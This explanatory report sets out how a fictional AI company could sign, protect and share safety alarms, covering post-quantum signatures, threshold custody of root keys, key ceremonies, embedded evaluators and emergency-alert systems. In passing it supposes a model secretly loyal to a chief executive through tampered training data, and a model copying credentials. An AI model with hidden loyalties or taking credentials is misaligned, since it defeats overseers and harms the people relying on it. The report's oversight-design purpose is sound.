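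Microsoft's replacement of its 2011 Secure Boot certificates caused a less visible failure. Secure Boot checks the signature on the software that starts a computer. The first certificate expired on 24 June 2026, according to Space Daily's *In 2011, Microsoft signed the Secure Boot certificates* (2026). Maldonado's *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* (2026) reports that the others had expired by late October. Computers without the 2023 replacements still start normally. But they get no new protection for the start-up process, including fixes for newly discovered flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft begins Secure Boot certificate update for Windows devices* (2026). Some computers can't take the new certificates until their manufacturer supplies a firmware update, and unsupported versions of Windows won't receive them.

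A recipient can lose the channel that would have delivered the new trust anchor. Windows Forum's *Windows Update Certificate Expiry in 2027* (2026) reports that some supported Windows devices may lose access to Windows Update if they don't have certain security updates by 17 May or 19 June 2027.

If Larkfield changed its root and the regulator missed the change, her software would reject every genuine alarm. Real alarms are rare, so she might take the silence to mean that all was well. The monitor's hourly all-clear would reveal the problem within an hour, provided her software reported rejected messages instead of deleting them. Larkfield should sign with both the old and new roots until each relying party has verified a test message under the new one.

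### The cryptographic weaknesses disclosed in December 2026

Larkfield would also have to replace its root if somebody could compute private keys from public ones. A large enough quantum computer could do this for RSA, ECDSA and Ed25519 keys. In December 2026, AI companies gave their customers and governments a second reason to replace these algorithms quickly.

OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement on 5 December that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is meant to withstand quantum computers, and the companies said there is no immediate threat to the public. They reported the weaknesses to the US government, restricted access to the findings and are not publishing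 their methods. They plan to move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended, and to finish critical systems sooner.

Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. Larkfield therefore can't tell whether the signatures it uses are among them.

On 2 December the National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of America's most sensitive government systems to speed up their migration immediately, calling the discoveries, together with quantum computing, a "significant threat". In a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other agencies said the advances "do not present an immediate and widespread threat" to cryptography in use, as CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* reports. The two statements can both be true, because a weakness that is harmless today may still leave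 too little time for a migration that takes years. Experts interviewed for Geller (2026), *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but also advised businesses to move quickly.

Part of the confusion came from research that Anthropic published two days before the NSA's warning. Its main result was a quantum algorithm for some of the mathematical problems behind the post-quantum signature standard ML-DSA and a related encryption standard. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) connected the warning to this research. But an American official said the warning concerned a different discovery, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, and the companies' statement confirms that the two are unrelated.

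The published algorithm beats earlier methods only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Anthropic still considers ML-DSA one of the strongest schemes available, but the result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of mathematics ML-DSA relies on. The newsletter thezvi quotes a group of more than 20 cryptographers who reviewed the work and advised continuing the migration, using the highest security level each application can support, combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, and making every scheme easy to replace.

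### Why the root should move first

The monitor's key is valid for a week. Someone who works out how to recover it in 2032 gains little, because recipients will have stopped accepting it long before and timestamps will protect the old alarms. But a root that Larkfield creates in 2026 may still be in use in 2040, and anyone who can recover its private key by then can certify anyone.

Roots in hardware are even harder to change. The Block's *NSA urges faster post-quantum shift as crypto weighs Anthropic's lattice research* (2026) quotes the NSA warning that the algorithms in firmware signatures and hardware roots of trust may be difficult to update during a device's life, so a buyer who ignores them now may have to replace the device. From 1 January 2027, new American national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms.

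The old root's signature can also authenticate a new root only while the old signature scheme is secure. Once anyone can forge that signature, the regulator can't use it to tell Larkfield's new root from an attacker's, and has to visit the company again to compare hashes on paper.

Anonymous alarms that use group signatures have an equally urgent problem, because a group signature contains Chloe's identity in encrypted form. If Larkfield keeps a copy of her alarm and the encryption isn't quantum-resistant, the company may be able to read her name in ten years, even if the certificates have expired by then. A basic ring signature doesn't have this weakness.

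### Larger signatures, and two at once

ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, two post-quantum signature schemes that NIST standardised in 2024, both suit Larkfield. ML-DSA is fast and moderately compact. SLH-DSA relies only on the security of hash functions, which cryptographers understand very well, but its signatures are large and slow to make. The sizes below are in bytes. An alarm with two certificates needs three signatures and two public keys, since the regulator already has the root's public key.

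| Scheme | Public key | Signature | Alarm with two certificates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 | 32 | 64 | 256 |
| ML-DSA-44 (lowest level) | 1,312 | 2,420 | 9,884 |
| ML-DSA-87 (highest level) | 2,592 | 4,627 | 19,065 |
| SLH-DSA-128s (lowest level, small version) | 32 | 7,856 | 23,632 |
| SLH-DSA-256s (highest level, small version) | 64 | 29,792 | 89,504 |

Even the largest of these alarms is smaller than a typical photograph, so size is no reason for Larkfield to wait. Size matters more for chips with little memory and for the domain name system. Root.cz's *Výzvy při nasazení postkvantových algoritmů v DNSSEC* explains that post-quantum signatures can be too big for the short messages that resolvers normally exchange. Cloudflare, a large internet infrastructure company, began testing these signatures on its public resolver in September 2026. According to Domain Brief, ICANN's next root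 key, planned for 2027, is to use ECDSA. That key would therefore need replacing before large quantum computers arrive.

Larkfield can sign each message with both an old and a new scheme, for instance Ed25519 and ML-DSA. If the recipient requires both signatures to verify, a forger has to break both schemes. This protects against someone finding a flaw in ML-DSA, which is much younger than Ed25519, before anyone builds a quantum computer that breaks Ed25519. It doesn't protect against a thief who steals both private keys from the same machine.

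The recipient has to know that a message should carry two signatures. Otherwise, an attacker who can break Ed25519 will send a message with only a forged Ed25519 signature, and software that requires just one of the two will accept the message. Larkfield can prevent this by certifying the two keys as an inseparable pair.

For the root, Larkfield should pair ML-DSA with SLH-DSA rather than Ed25519, which would add no protection once quantum computers can break it. At the highest security level, the two signatures total about 34,000 bytes, which is acceptable for a key that signs about five times a year.

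Requiring two signatures on an alarm again risks rejecting a true one, for instance if the regulator's software doesn't yet support ML-DSA. The regulator could act provisionally on an alarm with one valid signature and telephone the control room, but require both signatures before accepting a retraction or a new trust anchor.

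## Who should control the root inside an AI company?

Larkfield's root key signs only about five times a year, but whoever controls it can decide whose alarms the regulator's software will believe. Suppose Chloe has a personal safety certificate. The controller of the root can act against her in several ways:

- Forge an alarm or a retraction. The controller certifies a new safety authority, which certifies a new key in Chloe's name, and every check on the chain succeeds.
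- Silence her. The controller can revoke the safety authority's certificate, which silences all 50 signers, or put somebody in charge of the authority who will revoke Chloe's certificate or decline to renew it.
- Find out who holds which key. The person who appoints the safety authority's staff can ask for its records of which officer received each role certificate.

Control of the root doesn't give anyone Chloe's private key, so a forged alarm has to use a different one. The regulator would notice this if she had stored the hash of Chloe's real key, or if she read the transparency log and found a certificate that Chloe never requested. But these checks work only if the regulator is suspicious enough to make them. Revocation can't remove an alarm that she has already received and recorded.

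### When the alarm is about the leadership

Suppose Chloe discovers that somebody has altered a model's training data so that the model secretly works for Larkfield's chief executive. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) calls this a secret loyalty. It lists insiders among those who might tamper with a model, alongside hostile states, terrorists and misaligned AI agents.

Chloe signs an alarm and sends it to the board and the regulator. The head of security, who runs the root, reports to the chief executive. By the next afternoon, the company could revoke Chloe's certificate, backdate the revocation to before the alarm, claim that someone stole her key, and send a retraction in her name under a new key. The head of security may refuse to do any of this, but the chief executive can appoint a replacement.

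According to thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, version 3 of Anthropic's main safety policy recommends that AI companies protect themselves against insiders, up to and including the chief executive. Banerjee and Aarne call for robust access controls, tamper-proof logs and insider-threat programmes to secure the systems that train and run models. Multi-party authorisation, which requires at least two people to approve an action, is a common control for the most sensitive actions. Anthropic introduced it in 2025 for access to its model weights.

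Signing keys have received less attention. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* includes signing and verification among the controls a developer needs in every phase from design to operation, but its table of controls doesn't assign the keys to anyone. If Larkfield requires two people to approve access to its weights, it should require at least two to approve the use of a key that can discredit a warning about those weights.

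### Four ways to arrange control

Larkfield could leave the root with its corporate security team, which already has safes, devices and trained staff. That team is probably the most competent choice for alarms about an outside attacker or a misbehaving model. The main weakness is that the person an alarm is about may be able to give the team orders.

Putting a separate safety root under the board would remove the chief executive from that chain. The board can overrule or dismiss her, and could reserve the right to dismiss the root's custodian. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee might do this job. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes it as an independent oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But directors may share the chief executive's interest in keeping an alarm quiet, for instance just before the company sells shares to the public.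 Few directors know how to run a root, so they would also depend on staff who work for the chief executive.

Threshold custody shared among departments and outsiders prevents any single person, department or organisation from using the root key alone. A dishonest executive would have to persuade people she doesn't employ to help her misuse it. The drawback is that several busy people have to coordinate whenever the root signs, and some may start approving the others' requests out of habit.

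The root could also belong to an outside body, such as the regulator. Larkfield's leaders could then neither forge a certificate nor revoke one. But the outside body would gain the same powers over Larkfield, including the power to forge a stop order. It also wouldn't know who had recently joined the company, so it would have to rely on Larkfield's records to enrol people. If it served many companies, one break-in could discredit all their alarms at once, much as the break-in at DigiNotar affected websites across the Netherlands.

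Threshold custody of a root reserved for safety is probably the best of these options for Larkfield. The corporate security team can still look after the equipment, as long as it can't use the key alone.

### One root for everything, or one for safety?

A separate root costs more and will get less practice:

| | One root for everything | A root for safety only |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | One set of devices and procedures | A second set, and a few more days' work a year |
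| Expertise | Staff use it for many purposes, and other departments notice faults | Staff use it rarely, so a broken backup may go unnoticed |
| Exposure | More people have a reason to request certificates, and replacing the root disrupts laptops, servers and software | Few people need it, and Larkfield can replace it by contacting four relying parties |
| Independence | Whoever runs the company's computers controls it | It can have holders of its own |

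The certificate policies that prevent staff certificates from being used to sign stop orders don't make up for the root controller's lack of independence. They limit the authorities under the root, but the controller can always certify another authority with any policies she likes.

Larkfield can reduce the extra cost by keeping both roots in the same building and having the same technicians maintain them. It can deal with the lack of practice by using the safety root on a fixed schedule, even in quarters when little has changed.

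### The DNS root key ceremony

ICANN's procedure for using the root key of the domain name system is probably the best-documented model. ICANN keeps the key in hardware security modules at two sites, in Culpeper, Virginia, and El Segundo, California. Verisign, the company that maintains the top-level list of internet names, signs that list with a separate working key. About four times a year, ICANN holds a ceremony at one of its two sites, where it uses the root key to sign the public halves of the working keys for the coming quarter.

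| Role | Who fills it | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | ICANN staff | Carries out the script step by step |
| Internal witness | ICANN staff | Records the time of each step and any departure from the script |
| Safe controllers | Two ICANN staff | One opens the safe with the equipment, the other the safe with the credentials |
| Crypto officers | Seven volunteers per site from outside ICANN | At least three must take part to activate the module |
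| Recovery key shareholders | Seven other outside volunteers | Any five can unlock the encrypted backup if the modules fail |
| External witnesses | Auditors, visitors and anyone watching online | Look out for irregularities |

Leaving out many smaller checks, a ceremony goes like this:

1. Staff take the module and a laptop out of the equipment safe. The laptop has no hard disk and no network connection. They compare the serial numbers on the tamper-evident bags with the record of the last ceremony.
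2. At least three crypto officers open their deposit boxes in the other safe and take out the credentials.
3. The laptop starts from a disc, and those present compare the disc's hash with the published one.
4. The officers' credentials activate the module.
5. Verisign's representative reads out the hash of the list of working keys, and the others compare it with the hash on the screen.
6. The module signs the list. Staff then deactivate it and seal everything in new numbered bags.

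ICANN publishes the script in advance and the annotated copy, logs and video afterwards. It controls access to the module but needs three volunteers to activate it.

Two incidents in 2020 show the practical drawbacks. In February, ICANN had to postpone the ceremony for several days because a safe at El Segundo wouldn't open and a locksmith had to drill into it. In April, the pandemic kept the volunteers at home. Some of them sent the keys to their deposit boxes to ICANN in sealed bags and watched online while staff opened the boxes for them. ICANN also signed nine months of working keys instead of three, so it wouldn't have to repeat this soon. Everyone handling the equipment that day worked for ICANN, so the safeguards against misuse were the seals, the cameras and the people watching.

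Larkfield could copy most of this on a smaller scale. Its root certifies only a few authorities, so a ceremony wouldn't reveal any researcher's name, and all four relying parties could attend. They should agree in advance on what to do if the holders can't travel. They should also remember that each of ICANN's modules contains the whole root key, so an attacker who could break one open wouldn't need the volunteers' credentials that unlock it.

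### Splitting a key among five holders

Secret sharing divides the key itself, so that nobody has to store the whole key anywhere. Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. Suppose the root key is the number 11 (a real one has dozens of digits), and that all calculations keep only the remainder after dividing by 17. To let any three of five holders recover the key, a computer picks two random numbers, say 3 and 5, and forms

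*f*(*x*) = 11 + 3*x* + 5*x*²

Each holder receives the value of *f* at her own number as her share:

| Holder | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | 2 | 3 | 14 | 1 | 15 |

The key is the value at zero. Three points are enough to determine a curve of this kind, so any three holders can work it out by multiplying their shares by fixed weights and adding the results. For holders 1, 2 and 3, the weights are 3, −3 and 1:

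3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 14 = 11

For holders 1, 3 and 5, they are 4, 3 and 11. The sum is then 8 + 42 + 165 = 215, which also leaves the remainder 11.

If only holders 1 and 2 meet, they know that the key is the third share minus 3. But the third share could be any of the 17 possible numbers, so the key could be too. Two holders therefore know no more about the key than an outsider does.

The key is vulnerable when three holders combine their shares, because the computer that combines them then has the whole key and could keep a copy. The computer that made the shares also had the whole key. Threshold signing avoids both problems because the holders generate their shares jointly, and each computes part of the signature without revealing her share.

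This is easiest in schemes such as Ed25519, in which the main part of a signature is

*s* = *r* + *hk*

where *k* is the private key, *h* is a hash that depends on the message, and *r* is a random number used only once. The holders share *r* in the same way as the key. Suppose *r* is 5, the shares of *r* for holders 1, 2 and 3 are 11, 8 and 13, and *h* is 4. Holder 1 computes 11 + 4 × 2 = 19, which leaves the remainder 2. Holders 2 and 3 get 3 and 1 in the same way. They combine these numbers with the weights they would have used for the key:

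3 × 2 − 3 × 3 + 1 = −2

On this scale, −2 is the same as 15. The whole key would have given 5 + 4 × 11 = 49, which also leaves 15 when divided by 17. FROST, a specification published in 2024, turns this idea into a full protocol that also guards against holders who cheat.

The result looks like an ordinary signature, so the regulator's software needs no changes. But the signature doesn't show which three holders took part. The method also doesn't work well with SLH-DSA, one of the two schemes recommended above for Larkfield's root, because hash functions lack the simple additive structure that lets the shares combine.

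Larkfield should therefore give each of the five holders a separate key pair in each scheme and tell recipients to require valid signatures from any three holders, as The Update Framework does. At the highest security level, the signatures would total about 103,000 bytes, which is still manageable. Anyone could also see who had approved each certificate, which would give the holders a reason to read what they sign.

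### How many holders, and who employs them?

If each of the five holders has a 5% chance of being compromised, through theft, bribery or pressure, and these events are independent, the chance that an attacker controls at least three is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.0012

or about 0.12%. The factor 10 is the number of ways to choose three holders out of five. If each holder is independently absent 10% of the time, the same formula with 0.1 and 0.9 gives the chance that at least three are missing, and so that nobody can use the key. It is about 0.9%.

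Changing the number of signatures required improves one of these figures at the expense of the other:

| Holders required | Attacker can use the key | Nobody can use the key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 23% | 0.001% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 0.05% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.00003% | 41% |

If too few holders can attend a scheduled signing, they can meet the following week. But Larkfield also needs the root in an emergency, to revoke the certificate of an authority whose key has been stolen. Requiring three of five holders is a reasonable compromise.

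Misuse is much more likely if all five holders work for Larkfield. The chief executive can dismiss any of them, they use the same laptops and login system, and they may all own shares in the company. Suppose there is a 2% chance that she successfully orders all the employees among them to sign. With five employees, the chance that someone misuses the key rises from 0.12% to about 2.1%. It is still about 2.1% with three employees and two outsiders, because three signatures are enough. With two employees, she also needs one of the three outsiders to sign, and the chance falls to about 0.4%.

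Employees may be cautious even without an explicit threat. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI recently dismissed three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately with outside collaborators. The three had worked closely on an investigation of the Hugging Face incident by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Someone who holds a share of an AI company's safety root would have reason to think about the dismissals before refusing an order, whether or not they were justified.

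Larkfield should therefore have at most two of the five holders, perhaps the head of security and an independent director. The outside evaluator, the regulator and a university could each appoint one of the others. The company's two holders couldn't use the key or block it by themselves. If they stayed away, the three outsiders could still use it, but only if all three attended and agreed. Because the outsiders could act without Larkfield, they should come from organisations that don't answer to each other. Larkfield could keep the equipment in its own building, as ICANN does, but it could then block every ceremony by locking the door, so one of the outsiders should have a second set elsewhere.

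### The authority below the root

Threshold custody of the root wouldn't have stopped the chief executive from silencing Chloe. The safety authority issues and revokes individual certificates every week, too often to hold a key ceremony each time. If its administrators answer to the chief executive, they can revoke Chloe's certificate without using the root key.

Larkfield can divide these powers too. The authority's software could renew every current signer's certificate automatically and require an outside holder to approve any early revocation. If a key has been stolen, Larkfield can warn recipients by telephone while it waits for approval. The outside evaluator could keep the records linking role certificates to individual officers. The root holders could also certify a second, small authority at the evaluator's office to issue certificates to staff whom the first authority had refused.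 The membership list behind anonymous alarms needs a similar arrangement.

### Evaluators working inside AI companies

An outside evaluator can be a useful key holder only if it is free to disagree with the company. Until recently, evaluators mostly tested models from outside the companies. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting some evaluators work in their offices, and the terms of those arrangements show how independent these evaluators are.

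Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessment teams, as CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports. The METR staff can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Otherwise, employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

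METR is the only evaluator with these rights. Evaluators at Anthropic's lowest level of access, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need the company's approval to publish.

On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four evaluators. Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models could covertly work against their developers. METR will examine misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, will review OpenAI's own alignment tests for six weeks. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

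The published terms differ most on what the evaluators may disclose:

| Evaluator | What the company can remove | What the evaluator may say about it |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Information in narrow, predefined categories | Whether the redactions were justified |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | How redactions affect its conclusions |
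| Transluce at OpenAI | Intellectual property and other non-public information, and all results on internal-only models | Whether the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions |

If an OpenAI employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). This is the most relevant term for alarms, because an employee who wanted to raise one about her managers would be unwise to go to Apollo first. OpenAI said that assessors can ask to speak to others, that no standards for such evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

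Critics wanted more, because OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the evaluators' teams and chooses which staff they may speak to. Transluce says its access isn't comparable to an employee's. It accepts no payment from OpenAI, and it will publish which requests for further access OpenAI refused.

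The companies also choose their evaluators. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what evaluators published, though the talks with Anthropic had progressed within days. Anthropic said this wasn't true of all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in it or depend on it financially or operationally.

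That would also be a good rule for outside key holders, but an engagement of six weeks or four months is too short for holding a key. If the evaluator's place among Larkfield's five holders ended with its contract, Larkfield could remove a difficult holder by not renewing the contract. The root holders themselves should appoint the evaluator's successor.

### Whose key should sign an evaluator's report?

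The evaluator should sign its report with its own key, under a certificate that doesn't chain to the company's root. If the company had certified the key, it could revoke the certificate when it disliked the findings, or certify another key in the evaluator's name and use it to sign a more favorable version.

The company should sign the statements that only it can make, such as a list of the models and records it gave the evaluator. For example, under Apollo's terms, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with employees unless it can establish the point independently or OpenAI provides "formal attestation", which here means a statement from the company, not hardware attestation. If OpenAI signed each of these statements, it couldn't later deny having made them.

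Redaction complicates the evaluator's signature, because removing a single word changes the hash of the report. Larkfield's evaluator can solve this with a method much like the one for signing models that consist of many files:

1. It divides the report into numbered paragraphs, attaches a different random number to each, and hashes each paragraph together with its number.
2. It signs the list of hashes and gets a trusted timestamp for the list before it shows Larkfield the report.
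3. When Larkfield requires a redaction, the evaluator deletes that paragraph and its random number from the public version, but leaves the hash in the list.

Readers can then check that the remaining paragraphs are the original ones, and can see how many are missing and where. The random numbers stop them from working out a short missing paragraph by testing guesses against its hash. Someone who has the full report can confirm that the public version matches it. At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee could do this, since it will receive Transluce's complete findings.

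The evaluator shouldn't keep its signing key on a computer the company owns. METR's team at Anthropic works on company hardware, and OpenAI provides the on-site devices for Transluce. An administrator who controls such a device could make it sign a different text. The evaluator can take the list of hashes out of the building and sign it on its own equipment, while the confidential text stays inside. But a device that has been tampered with could produce a false list, so the evaluator should recompute a few of the hashes by other means before it signs.

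These arrangements are for reports that take weeks to write. If the evaluator's staff notice at 02:14 that a model is copying credentials, they can't wait for Larkfield to review a draft. Transluce can take a concern directly to the Safety and Security Committee, but it can't publish results about internal-only models. Larkfield's contract should let the evaluator send a signed alarm about any model, released or not, straight to the regulator, and limit negotiations over redactions to the public report.

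## How can companies and governments recognise each other's alarms?

Suppose the credentials in alarm 418 open servers at Norhaven, a second fictional AI company, based in another country. Larkfield sends Norhaven a signed alarm and asks it to lock the accounts. Norhaven's software verifies every signature up to Larkfield's root, then rejects the alarm because nobody at Norhaven has accepted that root. An attacker could have created her own root and a chain of signatures that verified just as well, and strangers who ask a company to change its passwords are usually attackers.

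### Five ways to accept a stranger's root

Norhaven could have accepted Larkfield's root in advance through a direct exchange, in which staff of the two companies meet and compare hashes on paper. This method lets each company decide for itself whom to trust. But *n* organisations form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so six organisations need 15 exchanges and 30 need 435. Whenever one of the 30 replaces its root, the other 29 have to install the new one.

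With cross-certification, Norhaven's root key signs a certificate for Larkfield's root key, and Larkfield usually does the same for Norhaven. Norhaven's computers keep their own root as the trust anchor and check a chain of three certificates: one for Larkfield's root, signed by Norhaven's root; one for Larkfield's safety authority, signed by Larkfield's root; and one for the monitor, signed by the safety authority. Norhaven can limit its certificate to names ending in "safety.larkfield.example", which also stops Larkfield from passing the recognition on to a third company. If the two companies use different policy identifiers for safety messages, the certificate can list which ones are equivalent. Cross-certification may also lead Norhaven's regulator, who relies on Norhaven's root, to start accepting Larkfield's alarms without knowing it.

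A bridge authority reduces the number of agreements, because each organisation exchanges cross-certificates only with the bridge. The American government runs a Federal Bridge that connects the certificate hierarchies of its agencies and some outside partners. A committee of agencies sets its rules. Nobody has to use the bridge as a trust anchor, so a member can leave by revoking one certificate. But all members depend on the bridge to check newcomers properly.

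A curated list contains roots that its editor has approved, and recipients install the whole list. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla keep such lists for web certificates. They require authorities to pass regular audits and can remove an authority from their lists, as they did with DigiNotar. In the European Union, each member state supervises the providers of legally recognised signatures on its territory and publishes a trusted list of them. The European Commission publishes a signed list of these national lists. A Spanish court can therefore check a signature certified by a Finnish company, although the two countries share no root.

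Finally, everybody could accept a single shared root that certifies each company's safety authority.

| Arrangement | Recipient's trust anchor | Who governs it | Agreements among 30 organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct exchange | Every other organisation's root | Each recipient | 435 |
| Cross-certification | Its own root | Each organisation, for the certificates it signs | Up to 435 |
| Bridge | Its own root | The bridge's operator and rule-makers | 30 |
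| Curated list | Every root on the list | The list's editor | 30 |
| Single root | The shared root | Whoever controls the root key | 30 |

Arrangements with fewer agreements give the intermediary more power. A list's editor can silence a company by removing its root, and the holder of a single root can certify an impostor that everyone will accept as Larkfield. For alarms between countries, the European lists are probably the best model, because each government vouches only for companies it can inspect. Norhaven should accept each national list only for companies based in that country, so that a careless government can't vouch for an impostor elsewhere.

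### How American authorities sign public warnings

More than 2,000 federal, state, local, tribal and territorial authorities can send alerts through IPAWS, the system that carried Hawaii's false missile alert. Over 20,000 broadcasters and cable and satellite operators receive them. Direct exchange between so many parties would be hopeless, so FEMA, which runs IPAWS, stands in the middle. According to FEMA, a county that wants to join goes through these steps:

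1. Its officials take an online course of about two hours.
2. It buys compatible software.
3. It signs an agreement with FEMA and receives an identification number and a digital certificate.
4. It applies for permission to alert the public, stating which types of alert it wants to send and to which area. A state official must approve the application, or the tribe's leadership if the applicant is a tribe.

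After the third step, the county can exchange messages with other authorities but can't yet alert the public. FEMA thus identifies who holds a key separately from deciding what the holder may do with it.

FEMA once delivered keys fairly informally. Its *IPAWS Adoption Checklist* (2015) told new members to expect their certificate by email and its password by telephone. A certificate file that needs a password usually contains the private key too, so FEMA probably generated the keys itself and could have kept copies.

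When a county sends an alert, it signs the text, and FEMA's alert hub, IPAWS, checks the signature against its own store of public keys. The FCC's *Wireless Emergency Alerts; the Emergency Alert System* (2026) explains that IPAWS then signs the alert with its own key. A radio station's equipment checks that second signature, so the station needs certificates for one sender instead of 2,000. But the station relies on FEMA to check the county properly, and an intruder who controlled IPAWS could sign an alert in any county's name. A similar hub for AI alarms should forward the company's signature alongside its own, so that recipients who know the company can check both.

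American stations must reject an alert with an invalid signature, but they may still broadcast one with no signature. In June 2026 the FCC proposed that stations also reject unsigned alerts that arrive over the internet. It did not require this in 2018 because many local authorities didn't sign their alerts yet. The FCC acknowledges that stations might reject genuine alerts, but notes that only 23 of 20,682 participants in a 2023 national test reported trouble with the signature.

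The older system, in which stations pick up alerts from each other's broadcasts, is harder to protect. It sends data as sound, and a 2018 advisory report estimated that a signature would add 8.6 seconds to each alert. Each station that relayed the alert would have to sign it again, so three relays could add about 26 seconds. Every receiver would also need current certificates for all the stations it might hear. Receivers would normally fetch these over the internet, which may be down in a disaster.

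### Receivers with outdated certificates

Radio stations' alert equipment stores a chain of certificates for IPAWS that ends in a trusted root. If any certificate in the chain has expired, the equipment rejects all IPAWS alerts, including genuine ones. One certificate was due to expire on 8 November 2019, and its replacement came out only on 28 October, which left eleven days to update equipment across the country. FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Supplies Guidance* (2019) gave stations that missed the date another 60 days. During that time they couldn't pass on IPAWS alerts, but alerts from other stations and warnings to mobile phones still worked.

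The broadcasters' technology group NAB PILOT says the Federal Bridge had issued the certificate that expired. A bridge reduces the number of agreements needed but adds a certificate that somebody else has to renew on time. Another certificate in the chain expired on 28 April 2024, according to the Texas Association of Broadcasters' *EAS Digital Certification Update Required* (2024), and stations again had to update their equipment or lose the alerts.

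Station staff may not notice that anything is wrong. Before a similar deadline, Radio World reported a manufacturer's warning that equipment with old certificates might record the message "Signer UNTRUSTED" or just ignore valid alerts.

FEMA has also let its own signing certificate expire, which caused most stations' equipment to reject the weekly test on 12 January 2026. Mishkind (2026) quotes FEMA's suggestion to treat the episode as "a test of EAS device security". This was partly fair, because operators whose equipment accepted the test learned that it wasn't checking signatures properly. But Radio World's *FEMA Says “Expired Digital Certificate” Caused Monday’s EAS Test Error* points out that the same thing happened for several weeks in March 2023, and FEMA promised then to manage its certificates better. According to Radio World, the expired signature got out because FEMA generates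 these tests inside IPAWS, where they skip the check that alerts from counties have to pass.

FEMA also requires each authority to send a successful message to a training system every month, according to its *Alerting Authorities*. This shows that the authority can sign a message, but not that any radio station will accept it. Larkfield and Norhaven should therefore use the same software and certificates for test alarms as for real ones, and send them to the same recipients. Norhaven should also confirm each test by another route.

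### Why a phone abroad must know whose key to trust

Mobile phones display emergency warnings from the network without checking who wrote them. An attacker with a false base station, a transmitter that imitates a mobile network, can therefore send an invented tsunami warning to everyone nearby. ETSI's *Study on security aspects of Public Warning System (PWS)* (2022) examines whether governments could sign their warnings. It is the latest edition of a study begun years earlier by 3GPP, the partnership that writes the standards for mobile networks.

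At home the problem is manageable. A Norwegian phone could keep the Norwegian government's public key on its SIM card and reject any warning that didn't match. But if its owner flies to Japan, the phone can't verify a Japanese warning with a Norwegian key. If it rejects the warning, its owner may miss a real tsunami. If it displays unverified warnings whenever it is abroad, an attacker in Norway can exploit this:

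1. He sets up a false base station in Oslo that announces itself as a foreign network.
2. Phones nearby connect to it and conclude that they are abroad.
3. He sends an unsigned warning, and the phones display it.

The exception for travellers therefore removes the protection at home too. One country can't prevent this by signing all its own warnings, because the attack works as long as some other country doesn't sign its warnings.

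An ETSI study describes several ways for a phone to get the right key. One is for manufacturers to install every government's root keys at the factory. They would need a worldwide collection of authentic keys. Whoever kept it wouldn't have to hold any private keys, but all the governments and manufacturers would have to trust them, and the study found no obvious candidate.

Alternatively, a country could start with its own root and cross-certify the countries its citizens visit most. The certificate could arrive with the text message that welcomes a traveller to a foreign network. A few partners would cover most trips. If there were too many partners to manage, enough countries would probably have joined for a worldwide collection.

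The foreign network could also send the local key when the phone connects, but on old 2G networks a false base station could send a false key. To guard against this, the phone could wait before accepting a new key, since an attacker would struggle to keep up the deception for long. However, a newly landed traveller's phone would reject genuine warnings during the wait, and a false warning at an airport could also cause panic.

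With any of these methods, a stolen government root key could endanger phones all over the world. The study therefore suggests limiting each root to a territory, so that a phone accepts a warning only if the signature verifies and the phone is inside that territory. The phone has to learn its location from something other than the network, such as satellite positioning. It could also display the name of the country and let its owner judge. This would work for countries but not for districts, because most people don't know where a district ends.

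3GPP recommended none of the seven candidate solutions. With any of them, travellers might miss genuine warnings, and governments had not said whether they would accept that risk. If they wouldn't, the study concludes, "all standardization efforts will be in vain". 3GPP lists the planned follow-up specification as withdrawn. *You have been warned* (2022), a study of newer 5G networks, tested attacks on phones from different manufacturers and found that attackers could still fake or suppress warnings.

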